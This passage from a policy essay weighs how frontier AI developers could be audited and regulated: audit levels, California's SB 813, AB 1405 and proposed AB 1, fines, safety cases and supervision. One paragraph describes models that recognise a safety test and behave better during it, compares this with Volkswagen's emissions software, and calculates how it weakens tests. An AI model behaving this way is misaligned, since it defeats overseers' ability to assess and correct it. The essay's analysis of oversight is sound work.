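| **4. Very high** | Continuous | All systems, computing hardware and governance, to detect active deception | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier developers and level 2 audits as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They acknowledge that these audits can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. A level 1 auditor might notice that a developer forgot to run a promised test, but would have a good chance of missing a bad result that the developer hid.

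An auditor can also make what the paper calls an abstraction error, being right about one part of a company but wrong about the company as a whole. A developer may protect its public chatbot carefully while using a much more dangerous model internally. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came out of internal testing, so an audit of only the company's public products could have missed the problem. The same model can also become riskier if the developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. The paper therefore recommends auditing the whole company and treating a conclusion as void once its main assumptions no longer hold, which could be within weeks.

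The proposal covers all three main Gujarat reforms, though less completely. It would use standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and require waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. To re-check audits, they want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve the non-profit's standards.

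### California's verifiers and auditor registry

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditing, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets up a process for the state to recognise expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising these organisations and procedures for suspending them. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a verifier to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

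A developer might still want an audit for legal protection. Under SB 813, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This could encourage more audits, but it also gives developers a reason to look for the least demanding auditor that meets the standard.

AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct them. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the rules on independence:

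- Auditors may not evaluate their own work or have an interest likely to impair their judgement, but a reasonable audit fee does not count as one.
- Nobody may audit a former employer's work within 12 months of having a major role in it.
- Individuals may not seek a job with the company while they are auditing it.

An earlier version of the law would have stopped auditors from joining a company they had audited for 12 months after the audit. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor can apply for a job there as soon as the report is finished. The hope of such a job could influence the report just as the hope of a future fee could.

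The law makes it harder to disguise a shallow audit. A report must list any gaps in the auditor's access and anything in scope that the auditor did not assess. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish staff who report violations to the authorities. The state can investigate a complaint and remove an auditor from the registry. But the auditor gives the report to the company, with no general duty to send the state a copy, and nobody routinely repeats the work. The PCAOB, by contrast, picks audits to review without waiting for a complaint.

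Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, which makes OpenAI's support easier to understand.

### Evaluators inside the companies

California may soon go much further and require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Newsom asked a group of experts in September whether to do this. On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would make it mandatory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that the state's attorney general is a co-sponsor and that the bill follows recommendations in a recent report from Newsom's administration. Mowshowitz strongly endorses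 the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems first.

*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, describes "state-assigned embedded evaluators" at developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. These developers would also have to assess catastrophic risk before using a new model internally. The state's emergency services office could issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident.

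State assignment would adopt the first of the Gujarat reforms by removing the developer's choice of auditor. The office's summary does not cover who would pay the evaluators or whether anyone would re-check their work. The state could charge developers a fixed fee and pass it on to the evaluators.

| | Who chooses | Who pays | Who re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat's new system** | Random assignment | Central pool | Independent engineers |
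| **US public companies** | The company's audit committee | The company | PCAOB |
| ***Frontier AI Auditing*** | The company, under standard terms | Alternatives to company fees still to be worked out | A new body like the PCAOB |
| **California's 2026 laws** | The company | The company | The state, mainly after a complaint |
| **AB 1 (proposed)** | The state | Not in the office's summary | Not in the office's summary |

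An evaluator inside an AI company would notice changes that a yearly visit would miss, such as a new internal model or a relaxed safeguard. But inspectors at Boar's Head recorded problems for years while production continued, and evaluators at an AI company would also need a regulator willing to use its powers. The evaluators could also come to identify with the company's staff, so the state might need to rotate them, as accounting firms rotate audit partners.

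### Scarce expertise, secrecy and immature standards

Very few people can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and many of them work for developers or hope to. Assigning auditors at random also works less well when there are so few audit firms. If only three were qualified and audits were annual, a developer would get the same one about every third year, and the auditor would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. A long ban on auditors taking jobs with developers would protect independence but might deter specialists from becoming auditors.

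A small pool of auditors is a weaker argument against the other two reforms. A central fund can pay three auditors as easily as 300, and a re-checking body needs to review only a sample of their work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also work in teams, with one organisation leading and others supplying specialists in biology or computer security. According to Johnson, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, so at least some people are interested in building the profession.

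Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. An auditor who copies a model's weights or the details of its safeguards creates another target for thieves, and Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. But financial auditors and potential buyers regularly see confidential information under strict terms. An AI auditor or a re-checker could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises without taking copies. The regulator could see the full report, and the public would get a redacted version.

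The objection about standards is harder to answer. Citizen Portal records that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would lead to questionable audits. BSA, a software industry trade association, made a similar objection to SB 813. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses could not work without audited accounts, and called AB 1405 a good first step. But AI auditors have nothing comparable to the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors apply.

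Governments can write standards while auditors gain experience. SB 813 requires working groups to help identify standards, but an earlier version would have required the state to develop minimum safety standards through a new commission. Legislators removed those provisions in August, and BSA welcomed the change. BSA's concern about conflicting state rules is reasonable, but removing the duty to write standards will probably leave auditors without them for longer.

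A second auditor can already check whether an AI developer ran the tests it promised, repeat a sample of them, and confirm that the model on sale is the one that passed. These checks resemble the repeated readings in Gujarat, because two competent people should get nearly the same answer. But auditors might reasonably disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so re-checking that judgment could not show whether the first auditor was honestly optimistic or wanted to keep the client.

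## Do the lessons carry over to frontier AI developers?

Coglianese and Crum think the "guardrails" that people often call for are the wrong model for regulating AI, because a guardrail works only on a road that engineers have already mapped, and AI has too many uses, which change too quickly, to be mapped this way. They give the example of a ban on using race as an input to a model. The model could still discriminate by relying on zip codes that correlate with race, and a strict ban might stop the developer from checking whether it does.

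Coglianese and Crum favor putting AI on a "leash", which means requiring companies to look for risks, test for them, act on the results and keep monitoring after release. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her as a pedestrian or predict whether she would cross the car's path. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

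They would still allow fixed rules for dangers that regulators understand well. For example, a rule could require a chatbot to give a crisis hotline number to a user who asks about self-harm. Companies with a bad record could face closer monitoring or need a regulator's approval for their plans. Without continuing oversight, they warn, some companies will "go through the motions".

Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear's study of toxic pollution and Minor and Parrett's study of juice as evidence that planning rules work. Both are good studies, but they cover fairly easy cases. Factories could often save money by wasting less, and juice processors could meet the required kill rate by pasteurising. A frontier developer saves nothing by delaying a release, and it has no equivalent of pasteurisation. The argument for leashes also covers every use of AI, from film recommendations to cancer screening,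 while frontier developers are a small group with similar products.

### How well frontier AI fits the theory

Coglianese and Lazer recommended planning rules where results are costly to measure and where firms differ or technology changes. Catastrophic harm from AI is hard to measure. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare it with harm from medicines. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they can detect the damage and estimate how often it will happen. Regulators of frontier AI have no comparable list of dangers, and testers tend to look for harms that somebody has already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis similarly did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

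Test scores are an unreliable substitute for measuring harm. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that models soon reach the top of a benchmark's scale and that developers often leave out how uncertain their results are. They recommend certifying a developer's processes and monitoring continuously instead of relying on one model's score on one day, which amounts to a case for management-based regulation.

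Frontier developers differ from one another much less than juice processors do. They train large models on similar hardware and sell similar chatbots and coding tools. A regulator can therefore compare one developer's plan with another's, which makes its job easier than Coglianese and Lazer feared. Because developers are relatively similar, the main argument for planning rules is that the technology changes fast.

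Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give an example of that speed. Lawmakers had settled on training compute as a rough sign of danger when OpenAI released o1, a model whose answers improve when it has more time to think. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less compute than the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Plans can go out of date as quickly as thresholds. A chemical plant may go five years between hazard analyses, but a frontier developer can release several models in a year.

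Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which is the usual reason for letting firms write their own plans. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that some of this knowledge is hard to convey even if the law requires companies to share it. But while meat processors know that cooking kills *Salmonella*, the paper says nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous AI systems. A developer could therefore write an honest plan, follow it fully and still release a dangerous model.

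Deliberate misuse makes planning harder too. Unlike the *Salmonella* that a HACCP plan is meant to control, a criminal will look for gaps in a developer's safeguards, and a detailed public framework could help the criminal find them. Accounting fraud is the closest case with good evidence. Just as senior managers can override internal controls, an employee who can copy a model's weights can get around a chatbot filter that might stop an amateur.

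Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. Carpenter and Ezell describe a concern that training might encourage this. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly used software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI developer might not know that its model behaves this way.

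A simple calculation shows how much this could weaken a safety test. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models without ever failing a safe one. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 45% of all dangerous models. The chance then rises to about 5.8%, even though the developer ran the test it had promised. An auditor who checked only whether the test took place would find nothing wrong.

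Finally, much of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the developer. BP lost a lot of its own money at Texas City. A developer whose model helped someone carry out a biological attack might lose much less, depending on how the courts assigned liability. Competition also discourages spending on safety. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* describes how a company that spends more on safety releases its models later and can lose customers and investors.

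Frontier AI developers look most like the firm in Scenario C of Coglianese and Lazer's model, which plans willingly but will not pay for measures that mainly benefit others. Most leading developers wrote frameworks before any law required one, so regulators will find it harder to make them carry out the expensive parts than to make them plan.

### A handful of developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. With so few companies, the government could oversee each one much more closely than it oversees food or chemical plants. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest US banking groups. Assigning 20 people to each of six AI developers would take 120 people, while the same staffing for the 11,500 facilities under EPA's accident rule would take 230,000. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026)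 estimates that a highly skilled AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 120 of them would cost about $120 million. If each developer earned $10 billion a year, that would be 0.2% of the six developers' combined revenue.

Prior approval also becomes more practical. Carpenter and Ezell suggest prior approval may depend partly on an industry having few firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with roughly five developers, the government could assess models itself. This might be faster than building a market of private assessors.

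The disadvantage is that regulators will struggle to learn whether their rules work. Bennear could compare 31,000 factories, some with a planning law and some without, but six companies are too few for such a comparison. If each of the six had a 10% chance of a serious accident in any year, they would have three accidents on average over five years, or 1.5 if a new rule halved the risk. But even if the rule did nothing, there would be about a 20% chance of no more than one accident. By the time the evidence became clear, it would mostly concern models that were no longer in use.

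Regulators could learn much sooner from near misses. A single AI developer keeps more detailed records of what its systems did than most chemical plants could, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows. Regulators would need access to those records and a common definition of a near miss, but the state laws provide neither.

A regulator may also hesitate to close a developer when there are only six, just as the collapse of Arthur Andersen made it harder to threaten the remaining large accounting firms. With so few companies, officials who specialise in frontier AI would have few other places to work, and might go easy on a future employer.

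The number of developers could also grow. Carpenter and Ezell note that more efficient training and cheap ways of improving existing models could let many smaller organisations build powerful systems. A regulator could afford a team of 20 for each of six developers, but probably not for each of 600.

### Whether a fine would change a release

Coglianese and Lazer's model gives a rough idea of how large a fine has to be. Suppose that a developer earns $10 billion a year and that its own framework requires it to delay a release while it improves a safeguard. Suppose also that the delay would cost it 5% of one month's revenue:

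($10 billion ÷ 12) × 5% ≈ $42 million

The developer gains $42 million by ignoring its framework, so to deter this, the expected penalty (the fine times the chance of paying it) has to be larger than $42 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, which for this company is $300 million.

| Chance of paying the fine | Expected penalty, $1 million maximum | Expected penalty, 3% maximum |
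|---|---|---|
| **5%** | $50,000 | $15 million |
| **10%** | $100,000 | $30 million |
| **20%** | $200,000 | $60 million |
| **100%** | $1 million | $300 million |

A $1 million fine is too small even if the developer is certain to pay it. The delay would be worthwhile only if a court counted at least 42 separate violations. The 3% fine is large enough if the chance of paying it is above about 14%.

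These figures are illustrative, and both fines are maximums. If the European Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, the company would pay $30 million and still come out ahead. The delay could cost more than 5% of a month's revenue if a rival released a better model in the meantime. At 20%, it would cost $167 million, and the chance of paying the full EU fine would have to exceed 56% for the expected fine to be larger. But developers have reasons beyond fines to keep their promises, including their reputation, their staff's opinion and the risk of a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI.

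Developers are much more likely to be caught breaking some promises than others. Anyone can see that a required risk rating is missing, and publishing one costs almost nothing, so a $1 million fine may be enough to ensure it is published. Outsiders may never learn that a test was weak or that monitoring was neglected, and doing that work properly is expensive. Small fines will therefore tend to get developers to publish the required documents but not to pay for expensive safeguards.

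Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed federal penalties that are tied to a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Those fines would be large enough to matter to a big developer. But a larger fine for breaking a framework also gives the developer a stronger reason to write a vague one, unless the regulator can reject weak frameworks.

Letting a regulator hold back a release avoids part of this problem. If the model cannot go on sale until the safeguard is ready, the developer cannot gain $42 million by skipping it. But holding back releases also delays safe models. A regulator that took an extra month over each of four releases a year would cost this developer about $167 million, even if it approved all four.

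### The charge that mandated plans become paperwork

Several scholars doubt that requiring companies to manage themselves produces much more than paperwork. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that corporate compliance programmes are often for show. They can reduce a company's legal liability and reassure the public, but she found little evidence that they reduce misconduct.

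*Working Law* (2016), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, describes how this can happen under US civil rights law. Employers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, training and complaint procedures. Judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. California's SB 813 could have a similar effect on AI, since it makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant evidence in lawsuits over harm.

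In 2023, Julie Cohen and Ari Waldman, law professors who study technology, made a broader criticism of what they call regulatory managerialism. They worry that regulators have adopted companies' own management methods, such as audits and risk assessments. A public decision about what a company may do can then become a technical discussion of its procedures.

Plenty of evidence from other industries supports the critics, including the "check the box" mentality at Texas City, the walruses in BP's oil spill plan and the many companies that admitted to weak controls only after restating their accounts.

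Defenders of planning rules can reply that other kinds of regulation also produce empty paperwork. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) associates a "box-ticking attitude" with specific rules, since a company can satisfy their wording and ignore their purpose. Bennear's results are also hard to explain if plans are only for show, since some of the laws she studied let factories ignore their plans.

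The critics are most convincing about expensive safeguards that regulators cannot easily observe, which include many safeguards for frontier AI. Coglianese and Crum partly agree, so they want regulators or other outsiders to audit AI companies' management. One practical test of a framework is whether it ever makes a developer do something expensive. Anthropic's framework did when the company added extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4, though the company later dropped its promise to pause.

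### Five alternatives to relying on the developer's own plan

The main alternatives would change who judges a developer's safety work, how specific its duties are, or which companies the rules cover. Governments could combine several of them.

| Approach | Main change | Closest evidence from other industries |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval before release** | A regulator can veto a model after seeing its test results | German banks' risk models |
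| **Safety cases** | The developer must argue that a particular model is safe enough | British offshore platforms |
| **Principles, then rules** | Broad duties become more specific as knowledge improves | US pipelines and offshore wells |
| **Regulation of the company** | Duties depend on the developer's spending and cover all its risky activities | Company-wide accounting controls |
| **Supervision** | Officials see internal information and decide when to step in | Banks and meat plants |

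#### Approval before release

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, has studied how the FDA approves new drugs. Under what he calls approval regulation, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the tests and the regulator's veto reinforce each other. Companies test more thoroughly because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers, and they have reason to behave well because their next product will need approval too.

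Carpenter and Ezell analyse this approach for frontier AI without recommending it. The regulator needs to know what counts as a new product, but a developer can change a model's abilities by training it further or giving it new tools. An unreleased model can also cause harm, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, because thieves can steal it and the developer can use it internally. Approval might therefore have to come before a large training run, when there is no finished model to test. The regulator could detect many unreported training runs because they require so much computing power.

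Approval also depends on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology examines a proposal for a federal agency to evaluate every frontier model before release. The agency could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the agency missed its deadline. Supervisors can also approve flawed models, as they did with every one of the German banks' biased risk models.

#### Safety cases

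Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer write a safety case for each high-risk model. The case would explain why following the developer's framework makes that model safe enough, for example by justifying the danger thresholds. An independent reviewer would check the argument before the company's leaders or a regulator relied on it.

For illustration, they define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year that a model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Experience could not realistically confirm that the risk is below that level. After n accident-free years, we can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is no higher than about 3/n, so confirming one in ten million would take about 30 million years. The case would have to rest on an argument instead, such as one based on evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon.

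Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI because experts cannot yet write good detailed rules and the few developers can afford the work. They acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work, and that critics accuse them of creating false assurance. The Nimrod's safety case did create false assurance. A safety case for AI would need specialist reviewers who could refuse to accept it, as Britain's offshore regulator can.

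#### Principles that become rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, while regulators and third parties closely watch how companies comply. Governments would urgently build expertise and replace some of the principles with specific rules as they learned more. A few requirements could be specific from the start.

This advice depends on seven assumptions that Schuett and colleagues list, including that developers' incentives differ from the public's and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. The most doubtful is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, because GAO found that most meat inspectors could not judge a company's plan. British offshore inspectors have done better because more of them are specialists.

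Principles can become more specific, as the US rules for pipelines and offshore wells did. But the EPA has repeatedly added and removed the same requirements for chemical plants. Regulators may learn more over time but still end up with weaker rules if the politics change.

#### Regulation of the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies that spend heavily on frontier research, for example more than $1 billion a year. A developer that spent $2 billion on research and earned $400 million would be covered, although the state laws would not count it as large. A covered company's duties would extend to risks that do not come from any single model, such as a spy on its staff or the theft of a valuable training method.

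They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail. A pill that has left the factory does not become more dangerous when its manufacturer changes how it operates. They also warn against rules that apply only once a model shows a dangerous ability, because a developer could avoid the rules by not looking for that ability. Coglianese and Lazer's $2 million example has the same problem.

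The budget decisions behind the Texas City explosion support this focus on the company, as does the link between accounting fraud and company-wide weaknesses.

A company might try to escape the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this and that such a maneuver would be obvious in so small an industry. They have no good answer to the objection that smaller companies may eventually build dangerous models too. They also leave open what the rules should require, so their proposal could accompany anything from simple disclosure to oversight as strict as that of nuclear plants.

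#### Supervision on the financial model

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a system closer to bank supervision. By law, a company could train a model above a certain size only if it accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff. They might begin with informal advice, but in serious cases they could delay a release, require changes or revoke the company's licence.

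Supervisors would also learn about models that a developer had not released. That matters because OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came out of internal testing. Wills acknowledges that supervisors might defer to the industry or make arbitrary decisions, that their responsibilities might expand until they lost sight of the worst dangers, and that hackers might target the confidential information they hold.

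Close supervision does not guarantee that anyone acts on the problems supervisors find, as Boar's Head showed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

A different financial model has attracted more political support in the United States. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers under SEC supervision. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for frontier AI. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering one.

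Thomas favours this approach because an industry-funded body could pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff. He wants independent members to outnumber industry members on its board, to limit the industry's influence. A government agency would approve the body's rules and could impose its own if the body failed to act. The offshore industry offers a partial precedent, since the American Petroleum Institute wrote the safety standard that the US government later made compulsory.

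Nguyen and colleagues are more worried about the funding. They compare it with that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. They want AI companies to pay for shared testing tools but not for the process of deciding what counts as safe. They would also tie the companies' funding to access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or its models.

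The federal government has already intervened without a permanent system for doing so. Thomas reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Claude Fable 5 after its release, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The administration later circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, but it has stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.
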